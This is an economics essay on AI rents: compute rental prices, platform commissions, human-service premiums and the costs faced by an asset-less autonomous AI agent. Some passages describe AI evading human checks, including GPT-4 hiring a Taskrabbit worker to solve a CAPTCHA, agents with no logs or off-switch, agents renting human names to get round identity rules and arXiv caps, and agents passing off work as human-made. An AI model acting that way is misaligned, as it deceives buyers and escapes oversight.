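In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how the return on compute changes as AGI approaches. They treat compute as capital that serves only particular tasks, rather than assuming, as economists often do, that capital can move freely between uses. A truck, for example, cannot become a processor. They consider a sudden advance that lets machines do a whole group of tasks for the first time.

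People still do these tasks because no compute for them exists yet. The first processors to do them earn as much as the labor they replace. This is far more than other capital earns, so all new investment goes into compute. As processors accumulate, their return and human wages fall together.

At a level of compute that Korinek and Suh call k₁, machines have replaced the last person in these tasks. Wages begin to rise again, because everyone now works on tasks that machines cannot do and that become more valuable as automated work expands. But the return on compute drops sharply, because an economy needs different kinds of work in combination. A million more settled insurance claims add little if nobody is available to repair the houses. At a second threshold, k₂, compute earns no more than trucks or factories, and investors begin to spread their money across all of them.

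Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment may last a long time, and another sudden advance could restart it. But their result shows that a high return on compute today is weak evidence of a permanent one. It also helps explain how compute could account for nearly all income, as in Restrepo's long run, without earning any rent, because the owners of a very large stock of compute would receive a very large income even at an ordinary rate of return.

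### Fixed supply is not enough

If companies could not build any more compute, its owners might seem safe, just as landowners are. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this depends on what limits production. In one version of the model, compute is an input that works together with others, such as labor or materials. Its income is

R_c = η / (1 − η) · Z

where η is the weight of compute in production and Z is spending on the other inputs. If η is 0.5, compute earns exactly as much as everything else. Suppose that buyers want a fixed amount of output and that better technology doubles what any combination of inputs can produce. The same processors then need only a quarter as much of the other inputs, so Z falls to a quarter and R_c falls with it. As technology improves further, the rent approaches zero, although nobody has added a single processor.

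In the other version, compute sets a hard limit on output. All the processors together might be able to settle a million claims a day, while insurers would pay to settle two million. The price then rises above cost until only a million are worth settling, and the owners of compute collect the difference on every claim. They keep collecting this rent as long as buyers want more than the limit allows, however cheap the other inputs become.

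Song illustrates both versions with simulations that use invented numbers, not real economic data. The rent on compute falls from 64.28 to almost zero when compute is an ordinary input, and rises from 445.50 to 606.53 when it limits output. The two versions roughly match Garicano's distinction between too little work and too little compute. Rare chips can still earn little if they can do all the work that people will pay for.

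Song also asks what happens to rents elsewhere, for instance on land, as automation makes other goods cheap. People in the model buy automated goods, a good in fixed supply and ordinary goods. Some of the ordinary goods go into making the automated ones, and people consume the rest. This leads to an identity:

scarcity rent = (β / γ) · (M − E)

M is the total amount of ordinary goods, E is spending on automated goods, and β and γ are the weights people place on the fixed good and on ordinary goods. The identity holds because people split whatever they do not spend on automated goods between the fixed good and ordinary goods in the ratio β to γ. The rent on the fixed good rises with automation only if spending on automated goods falls.

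If M = 100, β = γ and E = 40, the rent is 60. If the price of automated goods then halves and people buy 50% more of them, spending on them falls to 30 and the rent rises to 70. If people instead buy three times as much, spending rises to 60 and the rent falls to 40. Cheaper AI work can therefore raise or lower landowners' income, depending on how much more people buy.

In Song's model, how much of the scarce good a person can use depends on what they own. Their share is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and the share of the good they own. With equal weights, someone who has 2% of the purchasing power and owns no land can use 1% of the land. When compute sets a hard limit on output, owning compute adds to purchasing power. In the simulation, a person who owns one percentage point more of the compute can use about 0.3 percentage points more of the scarce good. When compute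 is an ordinary input, owning it eventually adds almost nothing.

### What compute has rented for

Evidence from 2026 mostly fits the case of scarce compute. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese market report from June, describes on-demand rental processors as sold out and puts the wait for an order of 1,000 at 12 to 15 months. In September, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported a 22% rise in the rent for Nvidia's H100, using data from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. In December, Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gave Ornn's latest price for the newer B200.

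| Date | Kind of price | H100, per hour | B200, per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | on demand, large cloud companies | $2.00–5.00 | – | Zhu |
| June 2026 | one-year lease for the H100 | $2.35, up from $1.70 | $5.10, up from $2.63 | 中财网 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn | $2.69 | – | 정 |
| Early September 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 | $6.75 | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | completed rentals | $2.74 | – | EconoTimes |
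| Late November 2026 | weekly index | $2.95 | $9.52 | EconoTimes |
| Early December 2026 | Ornn | – | $8.92 | Сизов |

These sources cover different contracts and samples, so comparing rows is risky. Changes within a single source are more reliable. Ornn's B200 price rose 40% in the three months to December, while the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded a 20% increase, from $5.52 to $6.62.

The rental price of Nvidia's H100 is the clearest sign of scarcity. The chip was released in 2022, and older chips normally lose value when better ones appear. But the H100's rental price rose by 22%, or 59 cents an hour, in a month, reportedly because companies that could not get newer chips turned to it. That increase comes to about $5,200 a year for a chip that is always in use. The owners had already paid for their H100s, so the increase covered no new cost and was economic rent. The price was also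 unstable, moving between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 an hour within those 30 days.

Other evidence, like the surplus of servers that The Information described, points to the beginning of a glut. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic returned chips it had rented from SpaceX, and SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, from $15.50 to about $11. New US limits on remote access by Chinese customers also freed some capacity. According to Сизов, Ornn and the data company Silicon Data saw no lasting effect on demand from these limits. One cloud executive estimated that the limits might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, which he thought was too little to cause an extreme surplus.

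SpaceX's reduced rent is still well above Ornn's average for the B200, so its price cut is consistent with rising average rents. By early December, the data did not show that compute had stopped being scarce.

### How much of the income is rent?

Part of what an owner of compute receives only repays the cost of building it. Once a data center is running, its owner will accept any price above the cost of power and staff. But nobody will build another without expecting to recover the investment, including interest and compensation for risk. Over a data center's life, only income beyond this is economic rent that new construction could compete away.

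*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects contract prices that help separate the two. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and can bring in $40 billion a year, or $50 million and $40 million per megawatt. The cloud company CoreWeave does get about $40 million per megawatt a year, but only on contracts of three to six months. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another data center operator, pay just over $20 million. Five-year contracts pay $9.7–18.7 million, while construction costs $8.6–11.4 million a year if spread over the same period.

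Interest takes up much of the remaining gap. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt because its customers have excellent credit, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15–16%. To repay $50 million in five equal yearly payments, a builder needs about $12.2 million a year at 7% and $14.9 million at 15%. IREN's contract with Microsoft brings in $9.7 million a year, too little at either rate. The British company Nscale averages $13.45 million, enough only at 7%. These figures leave out power and staff, but they also ignore any value the building has after five years. On many long contracts, then, the owner may earn little or no rent.

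The $40 million on short contracts looks very different, though much of it may be compensation for risk. A builder who earned $40 million in one year and $5 million in each of the next four would receive $60 million, the same as from a five-year contract at $12 million a year. The low price of long contracts suggests that both sides expect rents to fall, as Korinek and Suh would predict. But builders also accept less in exchange for a guaranteed income, so the price reflects more than expected rents.

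If high rents last, owners recover their money quickly. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) estimates that cloud companies need about nine months to earn back the price of their chips. At Huang's figures for a complete data center, it would take 15 months, not counting power and other running costs. After that, any revenue above running costs and a fair return would be rent for the rest of the equipment's life.

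### The rent inside the price of a chip

The cost of building a data center is income for its suppliers, and some of that income may be rent. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. About 25% of that revenue went on making the products and 8% on research, administration and other operating costs, which left 67% as operating profit. If a megawatt of data center capacity costs $50 million to build and $30 million of that goes to Nvidia, about $20 million is Nvidia's profit at that margin. The data center's owner then earns an ordinary return, like someone who bought a taxi medallion at its full price, because the seller has already collected the rent.

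Some of Nvidia's profit is a return on earlier research, whose cost does not appear in one quarter's accounts. But even if its operating costs had been twice as high, Nvidia would have kept $59 of every $100 in sales. New competitors would normally reduce such a profit, yet Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% during a year in which its sales doubled. Nvidia therefore resembles a bottleneck in Teece's sense more than one of many sellers in an ordinary market.

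Nvidia also takes on risk. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about ten months of revenue at the current rate. The company expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. If demand for compute fell, Nvidia could lose sales and lose money on these commitments and guarantees at the same time.

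### AI developers between rents and prices

A developer that leases compute before prices rise can collect some of the economic rent that would otherwise go to the chip's owner. A company that took a one-year H100 lease at $1.70 an hour before the price rose to $2.35 then paid 65 cents an hour less than a newcomer until the lease ended. It could benefit by using the processor itself or, if the contract allowed, by renting it to someone else.

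Long commitments can also go wrong. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, an article in The Information, cites brokers who said some AI startups were quietly looking for tenants for servers they had promised to pay for. These startups can profit if rents have risen since they signed, but they have to cover the difference if rents have fallen. Anthropic's and Google's agreements with SpaceX carry less of this risk because they can be ended with 90 days' notice after an initial period. The two companies pay a high price for that flexibility, which HSBC estimates at between $22 million and $50 million per megawatt a year.

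Developers also face falling prices for what they sell. 中财网 reports that higher rents and cheaper tokens, which Phillips also describes, have made it harder for companies that rent processors to break even. More efficient software helps only briefly, because competition forces developers to pass the savings on to buyers while the owners of compute still collect the higher rent.

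## What do those who control access to customers collect?

An agent that can settle insurance claims for $2.95 an hour still has to reach an insurer with claims to settle. In Garicano's model, the price of that opportunity, p*, goes to whoever owns the work. App stores, online shops, music services and freelance marketplaces usually don't own the work, but they control which sellers a customer sees and can charge for it.

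Customers do not gain more time when AI output becomes abundant. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take about six months to play nonstop. Placement also stays scarce, because only one track can be first in a list, however long the list. Trust takes time to build, because a buyer may not learn that an agent drafted a contract badly until the contract ends up in court.

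In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell describes marketing as a "contest good", whose value depends on how much of it everyone else uses. If 100 equal sellers each spend $10 on promotion, each gets 1% of the attention. If all spend $20, each still gets 1%, but one who stops spending gets almost none. Trammell's central case is that doubling the supply of such a good cuts its price by no more than half, so total spending on it does not fall. Cheap AI labor can therefore make advertisements nearly free to produce while sellers keep paying as much as before to be seen.

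### A commission on a price that only covers compute

Suppose that competition has pushed the price of an agent-hour down to k · r_c, or $2.95, and that a platform takes 20% of each sale. The seller receives $2.36 and loses 59 cents an hour if it rents its processor at the market price. If t is the commission rate, the price at which the seller breaks even is

w_A = k · r_c / (1 − t)

At a 20% commission, this comes to $3.69, of which the platform gets 74 cents. A human claims handler who charges $20 but would work for $12 can pay the same commission without raising his price, because he still keeps $16. An agent has no such margin, so it must raise its price or leave the platform.

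Which of the two happens depends on whether insurers can hire agents elsewhere. If they can reach agents only through this platform, every seller charges $3.69 and the insurers bear the commission. If they can hire the same agent elsewhere for $2.95, the platform keeps only the customers who think its search tools, payment service and guarantees are worth an extra 74 cents an hour.

A company that leased its H100 earlier at $1.70 an hour could stay on the platform at the old price and keep 66 cents an hour. If its contract allowed subletting, it would make $1.25 an hour that way instead, so even cheap compute is a poor reason to accept the commission.

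A platform with no rivals could charge far more than 20%. If insurers' only alternative were a human handler at $20 an hour, the platform could take 85% of a price just under $20 and still leave sellers enough to pay for compute. It would collect about $17 an hour, which is what the first agent in this market earned before competitors arrived. Rival platforms would undercut that commission if customers were willing to use more than one platform. Actual commissions have been much lower than 85%. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 with a rate of 30%. Until 2023, Upwork, where Ball expects some self-funding agents to look for work, took 20% of the first $500 a freelancer billed each client. It then moved to a flat 10%.

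### Selling the top of the list

Ranking lets a platform collect more than its commission. Suppose an insurer's manager, whose time costs $20 an hour, needs six minutes to vet another seller for a one-hour job. That vetting costs $2, so the seller at the top of the list can charge almost $5.69 while the others charge $3.69. After the commission and the cost of compute, the top seller has $1.60 left. If the platform auctions the top position, sellers will bid nearly $1.60 for it. The platform then receives $2.74 from the sale, the owner of the processor receives $2.95, and the agent again keeps nothing.

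Amazon sells this kind of placement on its shopping site. It took in $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Some of that covers the cost of running the advertising business, and many of the advertisers sell products with healthy margins. Still, the sum gives an idea of how much sellers will pay for a prominent position, even when customers could find their products by scrolling down.

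### How Deezer and arXiv ration access

Deezer has made AI music less visible to listeners in response to the volume of uploads. Fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of its streams. Up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent in 2025, and Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

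The low share of streams does not show that listeners reject AI music. New uploads compete with decades of older recordings, so new tracks by human musicians probably also get a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also removes AI tracks from its recommendations and playlists, more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, which partly explains their low share. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

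In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries want labels on AI music. Among those who use streaming services, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Yet of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. This suggests that AI music reaches listeners when nobody filters or labels it, although the two groups are different people and a single track in a large library was enough to count. Deezer now licenses its detection tool to other music companies, so it can earn money from identifying AI tracks as well as from streaming music.

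At arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, the scarce input is volunteer moderators' time. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Gault (2026) reports that each researcher may now submit only two papers a month and have only three under consideration at once. In January 2026, arXiv had already begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where previously an academic email address was enough.

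The cap took effect on October 1, and the archive received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Such a cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but not how many people can submit them. An agent that wrote 100 papers a month would need 50 people to submit two each.

arXiv charges authors nothing, so it collects no rent from this scarcity. Researchers who already have standing there benefit, because each has two places a month and can vouch for newcomers. If a market in such favors developed, these researchers would be the sellers. Copying an agent does not give it more names to publish under.

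### Keeping agents out

Some platforms refuse AI agents even when the agents can pay. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) explains that agents can pay online in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. But a website cannot tell whom an agent represents or whether that person approved the purchase. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched two weeks earlier. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent, and Meta replied that users approve every transaction. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot.

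Security may not be Amazon's only reason for blocking agents. A shopper who sends an agent to buy batteries does not look at sponsored listings, so the agent threatens the income Amazon earns from ranking. TechSpot cites a suggestion by Forbes that the $68 billion in advertising is one of Amazon's main motives. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, similarly describes the dispute as part of a fight over who will control the customer relationship. Neither report proves the motive, and a shop that sold no advertising could still reasonably object to undisclosed agents.

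JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, announced in October that it would not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or act on them. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such access "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Customers can still share their account data through approved services. Other companies give agents limited access. The German bank Scalable Capital lets ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades the user has approved, but not make payments or withdraw money.

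American courts have put some limits on exclusion. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a ban on the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had broken computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They held that it is the user who accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

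Amazon still blocked Muse the month after the ruling. The ruling also does little for an agent that has no assets, because the court's reasoning depends on a human customer who has an account and lets the agent use it.

### Does human involvement become the scarce good?

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that if machines can make almost everything, human involvement will itself be scarce. He expects spending to move toward the "relational sector", where the person who provides a service, such as a teacher, nurse, therapist or hotel worker, is part of what the customer pays for. Starbucks, one of his examples, automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began to hire more baristas per store.

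Imas bases the argument partly on history. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% are today, because food became cheap and people spent their higher incomes on other things. He cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a lot on restaurants, education and entertainment.

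He also cites his own experiments, in which people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy than if it was one of many. For an AI-made print, the increase was only 21%. Imas infers that buyers regard anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even when told that only one copy exists. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made the stronger claim that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. Both accounts support a premium for human work, but they concern art, where authorship has long mattered, and are weaker evidence for a premium in hotels or tax advice.

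Trammell shows with a simple formula how strong this effect could be. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But satisfaction from machine-made goods levels off as K grows, while L cannot grow because the number of people is fixed. With L = 1, human services take about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild taste for human company could eventually dominate the economy.

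But Trammell doubts that it will, because many other goods also stay scarce. Natural beaches, patented products and restricted flight paths are limited, and people can keep spending more on contest goods, such as marketing and legal services, however much is supplied. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation currently come to less than 0.6% of US output, about half the share of mining.

Human services also use up the customer's time. Suppose an hour with a human guide gives one unit of satisfaction. If an hour of machine-made entertainment gives two, nobody who cares only about satisfaction will choose the guide, even if the guide is free. Customers' attention then becomes the scarce complement to machine-made entertainment as well, and whoever directs that attention can charge for it.

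Trammell's main objection is that inventors keep creating new things to buy. People now buy cars and smartphones, whereas an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's maker could limit the supply of its original drink as it liked, but the drink's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept inventing sodas.

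Imas replied that Trammell is asking about the very long run, while his own question is where spending and jobs go in rich countries as AI makes goods cheap. Imas accepts that labor's share of all income may fall, and that land, energy and compute may take a large part of it. In a comment on the essay, Trammell answered that AI will also speed up the invention of new goods, which Imas's model leaves out, so we can learn little about the future by comparing today's rich and poor. He noted that the rich have spent more on human performers than the poor since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending on performers is still close to zero.

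Performers are a narrow example, and Imas told Patel that a doctor is a better one, since machines could do the paperwork and diagnosis while patients still paid more to hear the result from a person. Nobody has measured how much more customers would pay for a person in most jobs, and Imas says economists lack the demand data to settle the question. Trammell also thinks it could go either way. His historical argument about labor's long-run share is the stronger one, but it is compatible with Imas's more modest claim that many people will still find paid work.

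An AI agent that owns no assets gains nothing under either view. If Imas is right, the extra spending goes to people, and if Trammell is right, it goes to the owners of whatever else is scarce. An agent could sell its work as human-made, and Deezer's blind test suggests this might fool many customers. The human premium therefore depends on someone who can certify where a product came from. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs of the future, and a certifier that everyone trusted could charge both makers and buyers.

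### What if agents buy from agents?

Much of a platform's power comes from customers who have little time or patience, and a buying agent has plenty of both. In the earlier example, the seller at the top of the list could charge $2 extra because vetting another seller took six minutes of a manager's time. An agent running on a processor that costs $2.95 an hour can do the same check in ten seconds, for less than a cent. The top position is then worth almost nothing, the price falls to $3.69, and the platform loses $2 per job. If the agent can also find and check sellers outside the platform, the platform could lose its 74-cent commission too.

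Banks could face similar pressure. 中财网 reports a warning from Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI assistants might move customers' savings to wherever interest rates are highest. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3–5%. A customer who keeps $10,000 in a checking account gives up $320 to $490 a year, mostly through inattention. The head of Wells Fargo called the worry completely exaggerated, because better rates have been available for years and customers can already switch online in minutes. His argument is fair for customers who have chosen to stay, but weaker for those who have never compared rates.

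The evidence that agents already bypass gatekeepers is thin. Daodu mentions 13 million payments by AI agents on the XRP Ledger, a public record of digital-currency transactions. This shows that agents can pay at scale, but not that the sellers were agents too, or that the buyers would otherwise have used a platform. The blocks by Amazon and JPMorgan show that large gatekeepers take outside agents seriously and can still keep some of them out. None of this evidence includes a measured fall in commissions or advertising income.

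Using AI agents to compare offers also has limits. A buying agent can read a thousand offers in minutes, but selling agents can write misleading ones just as quickly. For work that is hard to check, such as legal advice, a buying agent would still need evidence of the seller's track record or a guarantee from someone who can pay for mistakes. Trammell expects sellers to spend money promoting products to AI buyers, much as they now try to rank high in search engines.

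Control over access to customers could also pass to the companies that supply the buying agents. If millions of people let one assistant do their shopping, its developer could charge sellers for a place among the options it considers. Charles Schwab, the American brokerage, is trying to keep control of access to its own customers. It blocks unauthorized agents and promotes its own assistant, Charley. It also plans to give outside AI models a restricted channel that would let them read balances and research but not transfer money.

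If buying agents did end the platforms' control over access to customers, the price in the claims example would return to $2.95, and the insurers rather than the selling agent would save the commission and the cost of placement.

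## What does an agent pay for lacking a legal identity and a bank account?

A company that sells an agent-hour for $2.95 rents the processor in its own name, signs a contract with the insurer and takes payment into its bank account. An AI agent that acts for itself can do none of this lawfully. It has to pay someone who can, or find buyers who will deal with a seller they cannot sue. Both reduce its margin:

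m = (1 − d) · w_A − k · r_c − f

The identity fee, f, is what the agent pays per agent-hour to someone who lends it a name, company or account. The contract discount, d, is the fraction by which buyers cut the price they pay because they cannot hold the agent to a contract.

### What the law withholds

Only legal persons, such as humans and companies, can own property, make contracts and sue. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, start from the fact that AI agents cannot legally hold assets. If an insurer refuses to pay an agent for its work, no court will hear the agent's claim.

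An American bank must also establish who a new customer is. Federal rules require a name, an address and an identification number, plus a date of birth for an individual. Forming a company does not by itself solve the problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* that a corporation's directors must be natural persons in Delaware, the legal home of many American companies.

These barriers exist because no law makes AI a legal person, and some US states have explicitly ruled it out. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) also lists Tennessee, although The Regulatory Review still listed that state's bill as pending in June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2. It apparently went no further,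 since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on technology in schools as one of the state's few AI rules.

The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning any property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Whatever an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused. According to News From The States, the sponsor wants courts to blame a human and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill has no rule for an agent whose developer and operator nobody can identify.

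### What an agent can do anyway

An agent that holds the secret keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, no matter who legally owns it. Cowen and Pearson note that some platforms already let people create agents with cryptocurrency, no activity logs and no off-switch. But an agent also needs things that people sell for ordinary money. Denton observes in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that most hiring and purchasing still involves the regulated financial system. The exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars can check their customers' identities.

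The agent can also pay a person to act for it. Denton, a Bank of England employee writing in a personal capacity, gives a small example from 2023. GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out.

A company can give an agent more lasting cover, because the company has its own tax number and bank account. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows a company with no people in it. Someone forms a limited liability company, puts an autonomous system in charge of it and then withdraws as a member. Cowen and Pearson call the claim contested. Even if courts accepted it, a person would still have to set up the company, and Ohio's bill would void the agent's appointment as manager.

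Most agents that handle money do so for a business. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an AI agent can hold, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The account comes with identity checks and monitoring of the agent, and the business can step in. Ant covers all losses if someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or if the agent misreads an instruction. The agent does not own the account. It relies on a company's standing to use it, so the account is of no use to an agent without a company behind it.

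Such services may even increase that agent's disadvantage. Ant International (2026) also announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on shared principles for identifying agents across their networks. Once buyers can easily confirm that a lawful business backs one agent, they have more reason to distrust one that cannot prove the same.

### Is identity scarce?

AI agents would run out of compute long before they ran out of human names to operate under, even though they cannot create more people. The world has more than five billion adults. If each of them lent a name to eight copies of an agent, there would be enough names for 40 billion copies, far more than today's processors could run. People can also form new companies for a few hundred dollars each.

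Legal identity is therefore more like what Teece described as a complement with many suppliers than a bottleneck. If lending a name costs the lender $3,500 a year in trouble and risk, competition among lenders will push the fee close to $3,500, and lenders will earn no rent.

A platform can still make identity scarce by limiting what each person may do. arXiv accepts two papers a month from each researcher, so an agent using one researcher's name could post 24 papers a year. If the name cost $3,500 a year, the agent would pay about $146 per paper for it, no matter how little the writing cost.

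### What a lender of identity charges

The lender's yearly cost consists of paperwork and the expected penalty. If c is the cost of paperwork, q the yearly chance of a penalty, L the size of that penalty and n the number of copies that use the name all year, competition pushes the fee per agent-hour toward

f = (c + q · L) / (8,760 · n)

because a year has 8,760 hours. Suppose that paperwork costs $1,000 and that the lender runs a 5% risk of losing $50,000. The expected penalty is $2,500, which brings the total to $3,500. Eight copies deliver 70,080 agent-hours a year, so the fee is about $0.05 for each.

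These inputs are only illustrative, and the fee depends heavily on how many copies share the name and whether the risk grows with them.

| Case | Yearly cost to the lender | Fee per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | $3,500 | $0.40 |
| Eight copies, one shared 5% risk | $3,500 | $0.05 |
| Eight copies, a separate 5% risk for each | $21,000 | $0.30 |
| Eight copies, lender has only $2,000 to lose | $1,100 | $0.02 |

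Adding copies lowers the hourly cost of paperwork, but it may not lower the hourly cost of risk. If every copy is equally likely to cause a $50,000 penalty, the fee cannot fall below about 29 cents an hour, however many copies share the name.

The lenders who charge the least are people with little to lose. Cowen and Pearson cite the legal economist Steven Shavell's "judgment-proof problem": the threat of a lawsuit deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. A lender with $2,000 who faces a $50,000 penalty can ignore $48,000 of it, and so can charge less than someone who owns a house. Victims then bear most of the loss. Ohio's bill tries to prevent this by letting courts pursue the parent company or key stakeholders of a deliberately underfunded shell company. That works only if the shell has a richer parent or stakeholder, which an agent acting for itself lacks.

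The agent also runs a risk, because the lender legally owns the account and can keep what is in it. Eight copies that earn $2.95 an hour bring in almost $4,000 a week. A lender who only breaks even on the fee loses nothing by taking a week's revenue and ending the arrangement. To prevent this, the agent has to pay enough above the lender's cost to make its future business worth more than the balance. If the lender values a steady income at ten times its yearly amount, an extra $400 a year is enough to protect $4,000, which adds about half a cent per agent-hour to the fee. Protecting $100,000 would take $10,000 a year, or 14 cents per agent-hour, so the arrangement becomes more expensive as the agent saves.

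### What buyers deduct

Suppose one claim in 50 goes wrong and costs the insurer $15, and each claim takes an hour to settle. A company can promise to pay for such mistakes, which costs it an average of 30 cents a claim, so competition brings the price of guaranteed work to $3.25.

The insurer cannot sue the agent, so the agent's promise is worth nothing and the insurer deducts at least 30 cents. This deduction alone doesn't leave the agent worse off, because the agent receives 30 cents less than the company but pays no compensation.

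The insurer may also suspect that a seller it cannot sue will take less care. If it expects one claim in 25 to go wrong, it deducts 60 cents. That is a contract discount of about 18%, and it leaves the agent with $2.65. The two sellers use identical weights and identical processors, but their accounts look different:

| Per agent-hour | Company | Asset-less agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed price | $3.25 | $3.25 |
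| Contract discount | – | −$0.60 |
| Compensation for mistakes | −$0.30 | – |
| Compute | −$2.95 | −$2.95 |
| Identity fee | – | −$0.05 |
| Margin | $0.00 | −$0.35 |

Eight copies would together lose about $24,500 a year. The agent would break even only if companies charged $3.60 for the same guaranteed work. Companies also have paperwork and legal risks, but a large company can spread the paperwork over thousands of copies and would face much of the legal risk in any business.

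The discount matters more than the fee in this example, and its size depends on the kind of work. If the work is a program that has to pass a set of tests, the buyer can run them before paying and may deduct nothing for distrust. The agent then loses only the five-cent fee. But it has to trust the buyer, because it cannot sue someone who accepts the program and never pays. If one buyer in 50 does this, the agent loses another six cents an hour on average.

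A lender could remove the 60-cent discount by personally guaranteeing the agent's work. The insurer would then pay the full $3.25, but the lender would have to cover any mistakes. Unless the lender trusts the agent more than the insurer does, the lender's fee would rise by the same 60 cents. Even a reliable agent therefore earns less because others doubt it, whether through the discount or the higher fee.

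Exceptional ability does not make up for lacking a legal identity and a bank account, because rivals with the same weights have the same ability. As Cowen and Pearson write, "an edge every agent has is not an edge". An agent without assets can still make money where prices are well above cost, for example in a new market that few companies have entered. But its costs are higher than those of an identical agent with a lawful owner, so it is the first to lose money as the price falls. At the competitive price, the agent with a lawful owner breaks even.

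### What people pay for borrowed names

People who cannot work under their own names already pay to use someone else's. Sanctions bar North Korean technicians from American jobs, but some have obtained remote work with American help. In 2025 a court sentenced one helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors put the scheme's revenue at more than $17 million, and the money judgment against Chapman was for $176,850. If the judgment roughly matches what she earned, her fee was about 1% of the revenue.

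Three other Americans pleaded guilty later that year to lending their identities in a similar scheme. They received at least $51,397, $4,500 and $3,450, together nearly 5% of the roughly $1.28 million in salaries. On an agent-hour that sells for $2.95, fees of 1–5% would be about 3 to 15 cents, so the example of five cents is at least plausible.

But these payments do not look like a competitive price, since one of the three received about 15 times as much as another for a similar service. The fees also seem small beside the risk. Few people would accept eight and a half years in prison for $176,850, so such lenders probably expected never to face a penalty. The fee depends on the penalty lenders expect, and that expectation can be badly wrong.

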